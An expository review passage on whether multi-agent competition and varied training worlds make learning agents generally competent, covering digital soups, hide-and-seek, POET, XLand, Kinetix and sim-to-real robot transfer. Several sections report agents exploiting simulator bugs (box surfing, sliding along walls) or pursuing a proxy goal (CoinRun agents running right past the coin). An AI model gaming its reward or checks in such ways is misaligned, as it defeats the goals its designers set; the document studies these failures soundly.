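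The result depended on the programming language. In SUBLEQ, which has a single instruction but can express any computation, the soup was still random after billions of executions. The shortest replicator the team could write in SUBLEQ was 60 bytes long. In a variant of the language it was only 25 bytes long, but replicators still did not arise. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) observes that in systems of this kind the machine running the programs does much of the construction. Even the emergence of self-replication therefore depended on what the designers put into the world.

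Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, added tasks for the programs to solve. They divided 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes among 32 separate grids, or niches, and gave each niche a polynomial to calculate. A program that calculated it correctly got more chances to interact with others, but it still had to evolve a way to copy itself. At first, replicators that filled all 32 bytes took over, leaving no room for arithmetic. More compact replicators then replaced them, and the number of solved tasks rose. The replacement happened sooner when there were tasks to solve.

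They also ran an experiment that bears on whether more agents are enough. With the same computing budget, they gave the whole population a single polynomial, so that 32 times as many programs worked on it. They did this separately for each of the 32 polynomials, and these larger populations solved at most the 15 simplest. The population divided into niches did far better, provided that about one interaction in twenty was with a program drawn from all the niches. A program that had solved an easy polynomial could then spread to a niche with a harder one and adapt. Without mixing, the niches solved only the simplest polynomials, and too much mixing made them do worse on the hard ones.

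Here, a variety of tasks helped more than a larger population with one task. The programs worked out the order of the tasks themselves, but people had supplied all 32. Cicala and colleagues acknowledge a ceiling on complexity, which they attribute to the 32-byte limit and to programs having no way to cooperate on a task. The system solved more of the harder polynomials when the researchers built copying into it than when programs had to evolve their own means of reproduction.

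### Hide-and-seek

Organisms of 32 bytes have little room for intelligence. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained neural networks by self-play in a simulated physical world. One to three hiders and as many seekers played hide-and-seek in a space with random walls, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. The agents could move, grab an object or lock it in place. Hiders received a reward of 1 while all of them were out of the seekers' sight and −1 otherwise, and seekers received the opposite. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers could not move and no agent received a reward.

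The rewards never mentioned boxes or ramps, but competition led the agents to use both:

1. The seekers chased and the hiders ran.
2. After about 25 million games, the hiders built shelters out of boxes and locked them.
3. After another 75 million, the seekers pushed ramps against the shelters and jumped in.
4. Ten million games later, the hiders dragged the ramps to the edge of the area and locked them there before building.
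5. After 380 million games in all, the seekers took a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto the box and rode it to the shelter.
6. The hiders locked every box before building.

The ride, which the team called box surfing, exploited a design error. Agents could push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, so an agent standing on a box could grip it and move it. Hiders also learned to flee the play area behind boxes. OpenAI admitted that it hadn't known the environment supported some of these strategies. Two of the six stages thus came from false physics. As Christiano might point out, this adds novelty, but a robot standing on a real box couldn't move it this way.

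#### Why the sequence stopped

Baker and colleagues say that the space of strategies is bounded and that the game as it stands will probably not go beyond six stages. This is largely because only the team that locked an object can unlock it, so once the hiders have locked every box and ramp, the seekers have nothing left to climb. Small teams of hiders often ran out of time to lock everything, but they needed only to work faster, not to find a new strategy. Agents also went through fewer stages when the starting layout was randomized less, which fits Clune's suspicion that fixed surroundings hold agents back.

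The team had expected the fourth stage to be the last. If they had stopped at 300 million games, they would have wrongly reported a plateau. Training on smaller batches of experience (16,000 or fewer) never reached the fourth stage. A population that has stopped improving may therefore need only more computation, and this caution applies to every plateau in this section.

#### The transfer tests

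To see whether these skills carried over, Baker and colleagues designed five tests with the same kinds of objects, observations and actions as the game. They reset the final layer of networks trained on hide-and-seek, then trained them on each test. For comparison, they trained two other groups on the same tests: networks starting from scratch, and networks that had first explored the world alone with a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations.

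| Test | What the agent had to do | Result of hide-and-seek training |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch boxes slide behind walls and say how many went each way | Slightly worse than solo exploration |
| Lock and return | Find and lock a box, then go back to the start | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Sequential lock | Discover the order in which four boxes can be locked | Slightly better than both |
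| Construction from blueprint | Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as from scratch, but slower to learn |

These agents had built shelters in millions of games, yet they took longer to learn to build one around a cylinder than networks trained from scratch. OpenAI concluded that the agents had the skill but could not use it in another context without much more training. The team thought that a network's skills were tied to the situations in which it learned them, and that the gains on three tests came instead from reusing its way of perceiving the world.

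All five tests took place in the simulator the agents had trained in, so their skills did not have to transfer far. The differences were small, and most of the comparisons used only three training runs. Judging by the navigation tests, the agents' memory improved as they moved through the stages, but their performance at moving objects had no clear relation to the stage they had reached. Learning the successive strategies made them much better at hide-and-seek but only a little better at the other tasks. The researchers expected more varied worlds to produce skills that transfer better, since agents would have to use each skill in more contexts.

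### Languages that agents invent

Human culture accumulates mostly through language, so a population that invented a language might get past these limits. Byrnes pointed out that speaking and listening are each useless without the other. Training overcomes this obstacle in small games, and in 2019 Baker and colleagues cited several experiments in which agents had learned to communicate.

Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel (2018), in *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, placed agents on a plane with coloured landmarks. One agent's goal might be for another to go to the red landmark, but the other agent didn't know that goal. Agents could send each other symbols that had no meaning at first. They learned to combine separate symbols for the agent, the action and the landmark. When the researchers took the symbols away, agents pointed or guided one another instead.

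The designers helped in two ways. They trained the speaker using information about how its symbols affected the listener's later success, which evolution cannot do. They also put pressure on the agents to keep their vocabulary small. Without that pressure, agents tend to invent a separate symbol for every combination, so "red square" and "red circle" get unrelated symbols. Satwik Kottur and colleagues found in 2017 that their agents combined symbols systematically only when the researchers restricted both vocabulary and memory.

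The codes also lack properties that all human languages share. People use short words for common things, but in a 2019 experiment by Rahma Chaabouni and colleagues, agents gave the most frequent items the longest messages. Long messages were easier for the listener to tell apart, and the speaker wasn't penalized for length. The differences in content matter more here. These agents had only a handful of colours, shapes and actions to talk about, so a simple code was enough, and they had no use for a past tense, a story or an explanation.

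### Societies of language-model agents

Agents that run on language models already have a language and much else. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a language model plus a harness, the ordinary code that gives the model its instructions and carries out its actions. Researchers use groups of these agents partly to simulate human behaviour.

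Simulated populations can seem to develop culture quickly. In *Generative Agents* (2023), Joon Sung Park and colleagues put 25 characters in a simulated town and gave one the idea of a Valentine's Day party. The characters passed on the invitation, and five turned up at the right place and time. In *Project Sid* (2024), the company Altera ran groups of up to about 1,000 agents in Minecraft. Some took up specialised jobs, some voted on tax rules, and some spread Pastafarianism, a parody religion that the researchers had planted among them.

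It would be very surprising if a population learning from scratch invented taxation. But language models are trained on an enormous number of documents about taxes, elections and parties, so when their instructions describe a town, they can reproduce a town's customs from that training. If something was in the training text, observers can't tell whether the agents invented it or recalled it. The agents' parameters also usually stay fixed during the simulation, and anything they learn is stored in written notes.

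Some of these experiments do isolate the effect of interaction. Ariel Flint Ashery and colleagues (2025) rewarded pairs of language-model agents for choosing the same name from a list. The whole population settled on one name, although each agent could see only its own past encounters. Nothing in the training text determined that choice, and the population could develop a preference that its members lacked individually. But the agents had already learned from human text to follow instructions, keep track of a partner's choices and understand why agreeing was useful. Evidence about learning from scratch would require something like agents inventing money when their model had been trained on text that never mentioned it.

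### What the other agents supplied

Zaman's parasites are the best evidence for Christiano's view. They led hosts to evolve an ability that never evolved without them, with no reward for difficulty. Tierra's parasites and the first four stages of hide-and-seek also support his view, since the designers specified none of these behaviours. In each case, other agents supplied a series of challenges that a person would otherwise have had to plan.

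The evidence against him is that the series repeatedly ended at the limits of what the designers had supplied. Avida's hosts had nine functions available, the hiders had a lock that nobody else could open, and a range of tasks mattered more to Cicala's programs than the presence of other programs. Geb is the main exception, but nobody has shown that its continuing novelty amounted to growing ability. The populations were tiny compared with those in nature, so a larger one might find far more in the same world. So far, though, other agents have been good at making a population explore what a world offers but have added little to it. The hide-and-seek tests also suggest that what a population learns by exploring one world, even thoroughly, transfers poorly to the next task.

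## Controlled experiments on the variety of training worlds

The hide-and-seek team expected more varied worlds to produce skills that transfer better. Experimenters can test this by training otherwise identical agents on narrower and wider sets of worlds, then comparing them on tasks they weren't trained on. Such experiments have ranged from a hundred levels of one game to billions of tasks. How much they show about general competence depends on how far the test tasks differ from the training tasks.

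### How many levels close the gap?

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced the random mazes, used a simpler game called CoinRun for its main experiment. A character starts at the far left of a level and must reach a coin at the far right without touching an obstacle. Only the coin earns a reward. The researchers trained some agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 generated levels and others on a new level every time, about two million in total. All the agents trained for 256 million steps. The table gives the percentage of levels that two kinds of network solved.

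| Training levels | Smaller network, familiar levels | Smaller network, new levels | Larger network, familiar levels | Larger network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Always new | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, both networks nearly mastered those levels but failed a third of the new ones. The larger network narrowed the gap between familiar and new levels to within one percentage point at 8,000 levels, but the smaller one still had a wider gap at 16,000. The number of levels needed therefore depends on both the agent and what the game requires of it. The mazes look simpler than CoinRun, yet agents needed 64,000 of them to narrow the gap to within one point. The researchers suspected that memory was the difficulty,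 since a maze agent has to recall where it has been.

Training on more levels sometimes improved play even on the training levels themselves. In a harder version of the game, with many coins scattered over platforms, agents trained on 100 levels scored 14.0 on those levels and 2.2 on new ones. Agents trained on 409,600 levels scored 15.2 on both. The researchers attribute the improvement to easy levels in the larger set, which prepare the agent for harder ones if it learns something the levels have in common.

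*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* extended the work to 16 games, a collection called Procgen. In one test, agents played the levels of each game in a fixed order, and a failure sent them back to the beginning. They became competent at the first several levels, but shuffling the order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game.

In the usual Procgen protocol, as *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) describes it, researchers train a separate agent for each of the 16 games, on 200 levels in the easy setting or 500 in the hard one, and test it on the full range of levels of that game. The standard score therefore measures how well agents cope with new levels, not the effect of variety between games. Because the games share the same image size and the same 15 actions, a researcher could instead train one agent on 15 games and test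 it on the remaining one.

An agent can get perfect results on new levels without having learned the intended goal. In ordinary CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. When Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) put it elsewhere, trained agents often ran past it to the end. They had learned to go right, which had earned the same reward as fetching the coin in every level they had seen. Placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels made this mistake much less common. A few levels that vary the right feature can therefore correct a mistake that thousands of ordinary levels can't, but the designer has to know which feature to vary.

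### More words and a different point of view

Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent*, studied how agents recombine what they know. A person who understands "lift the pencil" and "find the helicopter" will understand "lift the helicopter" without practice. The team trained an agent in a simulated three-dimensional room to find every object in a set but lift only some. It then lifted the other objects on request with almost no errors. When they taught it to lift every object but put only some on a bed or a tray, it placed the rest correctly more than 90% of the time.

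Negation was harder. The agent learned instructions such as "find a box" for all objects, but "find something that is not a box" for only some. Each test offered two objects, so guessing would be right half the time. After training on negation with six words, the agent was right on only 40% of tests with other words, which means it usually went to the object it should have avoided. Training with 40 words raised this to 60%, and 100 words to 78%. The rooms and rules stayed the same, and only the number of words negated in training changed.

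Hill and colleagues then varied the kind of world by building a flat version of the putting task on a nine-by-nine grid, which the agent saw whole from above. In both versions, the agent practised putting only three of the ten objects on the bed, then had to put the other seven there in the test. Agents in the room succeeded 63% of the time, and agents on the grid 40%.

Most of the three-dimensional room's advantage came from the agent's point of view, which takes hardly any computation to change. When Hill and colleagues let the agent see only the five-by-five patch of the grid around itself, so that the view scrolled as it moved, its success rate rose to 60%, almost as high as in the room. They think this view helps because the agent always appears in the same place in it. In further tests, merely hiding part of the grid did not have the same effect.

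Moving through a scene also helped. The team trained a network to pick out, say, a red ball from a single still image, and compared it with an agent that walked up to the ball and so saw it from many distances and angles. On new combinations of colour and shape, the still-image network was right 80% of the time and the agent was right every time. An agent gets this variety just by moving, even in a room with two objects.

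These experiments had only five agents in each condition, and the tests covered new combinations of familiar words in a familiar room. Lifting was also nearly the same action for every object in the simulator, so an agent that could lift a pencil already had the movements for lifting a helicopter. Hill and colleagues acknowledge that even their most realistic world is far simpler than the real one. Their results are still relevant to Shah's doubt, because part of what a richer world provided could be reproduced easily in a crude one.

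### POET: courses that grow with the walkers

In these experiments the researchers fixed the range of training worlds in advance. POET, the program that Clune gave as an example of his third pillar, extends the range as the agents improve. In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) applied it to a two-legged walker that crosses a two-dimensional landscape, seen from the side, from left to right. The walker's network has only about 2,800 parameters. The walker gains points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. It solves the course if it reaches the far end with a score of at least 230.

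The program starts with level ground and an untrained walker, then repeats these steps:

1. It takes courses on which the paired walker already scores at least 200 and changes them slightly at random, for example by making the stumps 0.2 units taller or the gaps 0.4 units wider.
2. It tries the parent course's walker on each new course. A score below 50 means that the course is too hard for now, and one above 300 that it is too easy. The program discards both kinds and prefers the most unusual of the rest.
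3. It trains each walker on its own course.
4. It tests each walker on the other courses and replaces the resident wherever a visitor does better.
5. Once there are 20 courses, it retires the oldest to make room for new ones.

When Wang and colleagues stopped the program from replacing residents, it never solved any course in their hardest category. Replacement helped in one run where a walker on level ground had learned to shuffle along on its knees. A copy of that walker went to a course with stumps, where it kept stumbling until it learned to stand up. After 1,175 rounds, the program moved the standing walker back to the level ground, where it reached a score of 349. The kneeling walker reached only 309 with the same further training. About half of all attempts to replace a resident succeeded.

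They also trained new walkers directly on courses that POET had generated and solved. On three of these courses, the best scores in five attempts were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. The walkers had learned to stop in front of the first serious obstacle, because standing still avoids the penalty for falling. A curriculum that made the course harder step by step, using as much computation as POET, often reached the easier targets but not the harder ones.

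This is a small version of Ngo's worry about hard paths. The network and the training method could produce a good walker, but training that began on the difficult course got stuck in a poor habit. Practice on other courses avoided this problem. The comparison somewhat favours POET, since Wang and colleagues chose the targets from courses that it had already solved. A course picked by a person might be very different from any that POET generated.

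POET also provides less evidence about general competence than its name suggests. Each walker trains for its own course, and Wang and colleagues did not test any walker on a set of held-out courses. The variety helped the program find difficult skills, which is different from making one agent good at many things.

#### Running out of obstacles

A handful of numbers, each with a maximum, describe the original courses: stump height, gap width, step height, number of steps, and ground roughness. Wang and colleagues noted that the program could eventually reach the limit of difficulty, and that the walker's fixed body would in any case prevent it from crossing very wide gaps.

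The sequel, *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020), replaced the list of numbers with a small neural network that gives the height of the ground at every point. The network can grow, so in principle it can produce a landscape of any shape. The team could no longer recognise an unusual course by comparing stump heights, so they ranked all the walkers by their score on each course. A new course probably demands something new if it puts the walkers in a very different order, perhaps because one that wastes energy by lifting its leg high is suddenly the best.

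The measure of progress was the number of courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for any walker so far and that the program later solved. In the original version, this number stopped rising after about 20,000 rounds. In the enhanced version, it was still rising when the experiment ended at 60,000 rounds, though a little more slowly after 30,000. One such run took about 12 days on 750 processor cores.

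Wang and colleagues expected even this version to run out of variety eventually. Its network can draw any landscape, but it will never produce a door, a tool or another walker. They considered the algorithm itself potentially unlimited if given a world without bounds. The difficulty is therefore still in building the world, as Shah had said.

### Choosing levels by regret

POET's thresholds of 50 and 300 are rules of thumb for one walking game. A more general method is to choose levels where the agent's regret is high. Suppose a maze agent has learned to follow the wall, and a generator offers it four mazes. A perfect run would earn close to 1, after a small deduction for time.

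| Maze | Agent's return | Best possible return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short corridor | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Long maze without loops | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Exit inside a loop | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Exit walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A program that selects the maze with the highest regret chooses the loop, where wall-following fails, whereas one that selected the lowest return would choose the maze with no way out, where there is nothing to learn. If practice raises the agent's return in the loop to 0.75, its regret there falls to 0.05 and the long maze becomes the next choice. The agent's weaknesses therefore determine the order of lessons, and nobody has to write it down. In Samvelyan's experiments with this method, the walls in a game of laser tag became denser during training and the racetracks gained more sharp turns.

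But the third column is usually unknown. Michael Dennis and colleagues (2020) estimated it by training a second agent on the same levels and subtracting the first agent's return from the second's. If the second agent earns 0.60 in the maze with the loop, the estimated regret is 0.50. But if it also goes round in circles and earns 0.10, the estimate is zero and the program discards the most useful maze.

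Alexander Rutherford and colleagues (2024) found that some popular estimates of regret correlated more closely with the agent's success rate than with regret itself. They proposed a simpler score, p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. The score is zero when the agent always fails or always succeeds, and highest, at 0.25, when it succeeds half the time.

When training involves an opponent, the program has to choose the level and the opponent together. Suppose the agent's regret against a long-range shooter is 0.9 in an open field and 0.1 in a maze, while against an ambusher it is 0.5 in the field and 0.7 in the maze. On average, the ambusher is the more instructive opponent (0.6 against 0.5) and the field is the more instructive level (0.7 against 0.4). A program that used these averages to choose each separately would pick the ambusher in the field, where regret is only 0.5, and miss the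 shooter in the field, where it is 0.9. Samvelyan's MAESTRO avoids this by keeping a separate store of difficult levels for each opponent.

All of these methods use training time better, but they can select only from what the generator can make. If it makes only mazes without loops, wall-following solves every one, and these methods cannot find a maze where it fails.

### XLand and AdA: millions and billions of tasks

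With XLand, DeepMind tried to make the range of tasks very large. An XLand task combines a generated three-dimensional landscape, a goal for each player and a choice of other players. The goals combine simple relations between players, objects and floors, such as being near, holding or seeing something. One goal might be to hold a purple pyramid while staying out of an opponent's sight. DeepMind reports that each agent in the final generation trained on 3.4 million different tasks, drawn from about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds.

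The agents in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) learned from their own play, without human demonstrations. They trained in successive populations, and each new population started by imitating the best agent from the previous one. The team judged agents by percentiles of their scores over many tasks, after adjusting each score for how high a score the task allowed. An average would have let an agent make up for complete failure at some tasks by excelling at others.

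The held-out tasks included new generated games and some written by people, such as versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* reports that agents failed catastrophically on only a small percentage of the evaluation tasks, which were impossible for humans too. This was a low bar, because a catastrophic failure meant earning no reward at all, and an agent could avoid that by meeting its goal for a moment. Agents often seemed to move objects around until the goal happened to be met, then stop, which is a useful general habit but falls well short of planning.

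Further training provides better evidence. With about half an hour of practice on new, complex tasks, DeepMind's agents learned tasks that agents starting from scratch did not learn at all in the same time. Hide-and-seek training had given agents no such head start at building a new kind of shelter. The two experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but Baker and colleagues had predicted this contrast.

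In 2023 another DeepMind team trained an agent called AdA in an extended version of XLand. They added hidden rules, such as one that replaces two objects with a third when they touch. AdA had several attempts at each task and had to work out the rules during them. Its parameters stayed fixed throughout, so it could improve only by remembering what had happened. Producing this kind of learner is the goal of Clune's second pillar.

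AdA improved about as fast as human players over a few attempts at held-out tasks designed by people, though it did not solve all of them. When the team varied the number of training tasks, agents trained on a pool of 25 billion did better on held-out tasks than agents trained on a pool of 200 million. Larger networks and longer memories also helped.

#### Why billions of tasks may hold little variety

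A gain from enlarging the pool from 200 million tasks to 25 billion suggests that the agent was still finding something new in the larger pool. But the tasks far outnumber the skills they require. For example, a generator with four relations (near, on, sees and holds) and 12 kinds of object has 132 ordered pairs of objects, so it can make 528 statements, or 1,056 if each can also be negated. Combining any three of these into a goal gives about 196 million goals, or 196 billion tasks across 1,000 maps.

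An agent can do most of these tasks if it can recognise 12 kinds of object, find its way around, and carry things and put them down. A thirteenth kind of object adds another 127 billion tasks but only one more thing to recognise. Adding rope-cutting might create fewer new tasks, but it would require a new skill.

The combinations have some value. Two goals can conflict, forcing the agent to give up one to achieve the other, and an opponent may interfere with both. Hill and colleagues also showed that practice with more combinations helps an agent apply a word such as "not" in new cases. In AdA's world, the hidden rules made experimenting a skill worth learning, and that skill might be useful well beyond coloured shapes. But a designer had written the kinds of rule that AdA could discover. It faced billions of puzzles of a similar type, whereas the real world also contains types that nobody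 has listed.

### Kinetix: building tasks out of physics

For Kinetix, Michael Matthews and colleagues (2024) generated tens of millions of tasks in a two-dimensional physics simulator. Each task consists of circles and polygons, some connected by joints, with motors and thrusters that the agent controls. The goal is always to make the green shape touch the blue one without touching the red ones.

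XLand varies the goals over a fairly fixed set of actions, whereas Kinetix keeps the goal fixed and varies the machine the agent uses to reach it. The agent may control a car in one task, an arm that has to throw a ball in another, and a machine of no familiar kind in a third. Nobody programmed rules for cars; a box with wheels and a motor behaves like one because of how its parts push on one another. This partly answers Ngo's complaint that an axe in a video game does only what a programmer has foreseen. It also fits Christiano's view that crude physics is enough, since Kinetix simulates only two-dimensional shapes that never bend or break.

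Matthews and colleagues used the p(1 − p) score to select levels and trained a single agent from scratch over billions of steps. The agent solved some levels that people had designed, including ones it had never practised, though it did much better on small levels than on large, elaborate ones. Training it further on a particular level usually worked better than training a new agent on that level from scratch. As with POET and XLand, experience of other tasks helped the agent learn some levels on which training from scratch failed completely.

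The hand-designed levels include imitations of standard problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart. These are fairer tests than more generated levels, because a person chose them without regard to what the generator usually makes. They still use Kinetix's shapes, physics and colours, so the agent never had to learn what a new kind of object was or what it should aim for.

### Has anyone tested competence outside the simulator?

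Within one simulator, variety reliably stops agents from memorising, and wide variety gives them a head start on related tasks. But the experiments on CoinRun, Procgen, Hill's room, POET, XLand, AdA, Kinetix and the Neural MMO minigames tested agents only in the simulator where they had trained, or in a close copy.

In *The Evaluation Trap*, Kalaitzidis (2026) argues that success on a fixed family of tasks shows only that the system has solved those tasks, because the conditions that would separate general competence from skill at the benchmark never arise. His argument is theoretical and doesn't show that the agents would fail elsewhere, but he identifies what is missing here. CoinRun agents, for example, seemed to be pursuing the coin, and only moving it showed that they weren't.

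The gap has practical causes. A Kinetix agent receives a description of shapes and joints, so it can't be connected directly to a game that shows it a picture. XLand was never released, and Choe and colleagues add that training in it costs far more than a university can afford. DeepMind has tested its later agent SIMA 2 in unfamiliar games and in worlds made by its learned simulator Genie, but SIMA 2 is built on a language model, so it did not learn from scratch.

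The closest result to a positive one is for a learning rule rather than a policy. Junhyuk Oh and colleagues (2025) used a program to search for the rule by which agents adjust their networks, instead of designing it by hand. The program repeatedly changed the rule to improve how well populations of agents learned to play 57 Atari games. The finished rule outperformed established rules when the researchers used it to train new agents on other benchmarks, including Procgen. A second rule, which the program found using 103 environments from three collections, did better still on several benchmarks that were not part of the search.

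This is evidence that variety can help outside the training worlds, and that more variety helps more. The transfer was limited, though, because each new agent still began with random parameters and had to learn its game from nothing, even if it learned more efficiently. The environments were also games that people had made over many years, so the experiment doesn't show that a generator could have supplied the same variety. The experiment supports the second pillar of Clune's plan, the search for better ways to learn.

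Robotics researchers also randomise the physics of their simulators. They have been more willing than others to test trained policies outside the simulator, because a walking policy that works only in simulation is of little use.

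## Robots trained in simulation: how much accuracy transfer needs

Any mistake in a simulator can cause a robot trained in it to fail when it tries the same skill in a real room. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, distinguish the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulated environment and the real one, from the performance gap, which is the difference between a policy's average return in the two. The simulation lemma limits the size of the performance gap in the worst case. Researchers measure its actual size in robot experiments, and by changing the simulator they can find out which of its mistakes widen the gap.

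### Where simulators go wrong

Much of the mismatch between simulation and reality comes from contact. When a real finger presses on an object, both surfaces give a little, friction changes with speed, and the object may stick, slip or come away. Simulators usually replace all this with a few contact points and simple springs, which are quick to compute. This simplification means that a grip that holds in simulation may fail in reality. Most robot simulators also assume that objects never bend, so they are poorly suited to teaching a robot to fold a towel.

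Simulated sensors and motors also differ from real ones. A real depth camera, which measures the distance to each point in view, is unreliable on shiny and transparent surfaces, but many simulators just add random noise to a perfect measurement. Simulated motors usually deliver the requested force at once, while real ones lag. A real battery's voltage also drops under load, so a robot that accelerates hard gets less force than it did in training.

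*Physical AI* (2026) lists two further mismatches that are possible even if the physics and the sensors are right. The training may lack variety, so the robot meets objects or tasks it never trained on. The simulator may also reward the wrong outcome, for instance by counting a part as inserted once it reaches the right depth, even if it would not stay in a real fixture. Mistakes of every kind grow as the robot acts, because each wrong movement changes the situation it faces next.

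### Correct the simulator or vary it

One remedy is to make the simulator more accurate. Engineers measure the real robot's masses, friction and delays, then set the simulator's parameters to match. If the simulator's equations are wrong, engineers can train a neural network on real recordings to predict the remaining error, as Bauersfeld and colleagues did for the air forces on fast drones. In a related method from 2016, Christiano and colleagues trained a policy for a robot arm in simulation, then used data from the real arm to learn how to adjust each action so that it had the same effect as in the simulator.

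The other remedy, domain randomisation, compensates for the simulator's inaccuracy with a kind of variety. It draws the simulator's parameters at random from wide ranges during training. An agent then gains little by exploiting any one error, and the real values will probably lie within the ranges.

### A puck on a table of unknown friction

Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, trained a robot arm to push a puck to within 7 centimetres of a target on a table. The difficulty is that the right push depends on friction. Suppose the arm shoves the puck and lets go of it at a speed v of one metre per second. On a flat table, the puck then slides a distance

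d = v² / (2μg),

where μ is the coefficient of friction and g is 9.8 metres per second squared. It slides 51 centimetres if μ is 0.1, 10 centimetres if μ is 0.5, and only 1 centimetre if μ is 5. A policy that had trained only with a μ of 0.5 might learn to let go 10 centimetres before the target. On the slipperiest of these tables, its puck would overshoot by 41 centimetres, and on the stickiest it would stop 9 centimetres short.

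Peng and colleagues drew the friction coefficient, μ, from between 0.1 and 5 at the start of each practice attempt, which lasted about four seconds. They used a logarithmic scale, so values from 0.1 to 0.7 were as likely as values from 0.7 to 5. A policy can cope with this range by keeping hold of the puck and moving it gently, so that friction hardly matters. Another method, which requires memory, is to shove the puck, observe how far it slides and adjust. If a shove at one metre per second sends the puck 25 centimetres, μ is about 0.2 and the next shove should be softer.

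The team randomised 95 parameters, including the weight of each part of the arm, the height of the table and the delay between actions. They did little to match the simulator to the real arm. The results table gives the success rates on that arm.

| How the policy trained | Success | Real trials |
|---|---|---|
| Everything randomised, with memory | 89% | 28 |
| Everything randomised, without memory | 67% | 12 |
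| As in the first row, but arm weights fixed | 64% | 22 |
| As in the first row, but friction fixed | 48% | 27 |
| As in the first row, but delay fixed | 29% | 17 |
| As in the first row, but no sensor noise | 25% | 12 |
| Nothing randomised, without memory | 0% | 10 |

The best policy did just as well, at 91%, after the researchers attached a bag of crisps to the underside of the puck. Holding friction constant in training nearly halved the success rate, but holding the delay constant or leaving out sensor noise seems to have done even more harm. There were too few trials to be sure of the exact order, but a designer who considered only how pucks slide would have overlooked delay and sensor noise, two of the factors that mattered most.

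### A robot hand and a Rubik's cube

OpenAI used the same idea on a much harder task. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained a five-fingered hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube. The policy learned only how to handle the cube, while an ordinary program worked out which turns would solve it. The policy accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience over several months of training.

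Choosing ranges by hand for so many parameters was slow, so the team automated it. Training began with a single simulated environment based on measurements of the real hand. A program then repeatedly set one parameter to the edge of its current range and tested the policy there, widening the range if the policy did well and narrowing it if the policy did badly. Gravity eventually varied from 6 to 14 metres per second squared. As with POET's obstacle courses, increasing the difficulty gradually helped, since policies that faced wide ranges from the start learned more slowly.

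The researchers measured the effect on a simpler task, in which the hand turned a block to one requested position after another until it dropped the block, ran out of time or completed 50 positions.

| Ranges | Average successes in simulation | Average successes on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by people | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Widened automatically, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Widened automatically, much longer training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

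The first two policies scored almost the same in simulation, but on the real hand one did about five times as well as the other. Each policy had only ten real trials, but the difference is too large to be easily explained by luck.

The test on the cube itself was a fixed sequence of 43 steps, made up of 26 face turns and 17 flips of the whole cube. The best policy completed the sequence in two of ten trials and got at least halfway in six, using a cube with built-in sensors that measured the angle of each face. When the system had to estimate those angles from camera images, it got halfway in two trials and never finished.

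Randomisation made the biggest difference to vision. The team trained a network on simulated images to estimate which way the cube was facing. Without randomised lighting, colours and camera positions, its average error was 4 degrees on simulated images and 129 degrees on real ones, which is about as bad as guessing. With randomisation, the error was 6.5 degrees on simulated images and 7.8 degrees on real ones.

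The policy also adapted to the particular cube and hand it was using. In simulated tests, its first flip took about 5.6 seconds and later ones about 4 seconds, and it slowed again when the researchers wiped its memory. This is a modest example of the kind of learner Clune proposes in his second pillar, and the variety in training produced it without anyone designing the learning procedure.

In addition to randomising the simulation, the researchers improved their model of the hand. They added simulated tendons and matched its joint movements to recordings of the real hand, which raised performance significantly. They made only a rough attempt to match the cube, so they relied on variety where they couldn't measure the hardware.

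### Agents that slid along walls

If accuracy is hard to achieve, it would help to know when a simulator is good enough. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, proposed judging a simulator by whether the policies that do best in it also do best in reality. They scanned a laboratory room containing cardboard obstacles and built a copy of it in Habitat, a simulator of building interiors that researchers had used for a navigation contest that year. They then tested nine navigation policies between the same points in both rooms, for a total of 810 runs.

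With the contest's settings, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.18, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Nearly all the policies looked close to perfect in simulation, but their success in the real room varied widely.

The simulator's handling of collisions was a large part of the explanation. A simulated robot that drove into a wall slid along it instead of stopping. Many video games do the same because it makes characters easier to steer. The agents learned to take shortcuts by sliding along walls. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line from start to finish, even if that line passed through a wall, so some of the agents' routes counted as shorter than the shortest possible route. The real robot stopped whenever it touched a wall, so these shortcuts failed.

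Turning off sliding in the test simulator raised the correlation to 0.844. This figure is probably optimistic, because the team tried sliding on and off with 11 levels of simulated motor noise and picked the best of these 22 combinations using the same nine policies and room. The best setting had no motor noise, which is odd because real motors are noisy. Kadian and colleagues suggest that their noise model was wrong, in which case leaving the noise out was better than simulating it badly.

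### Less physics, better navigation

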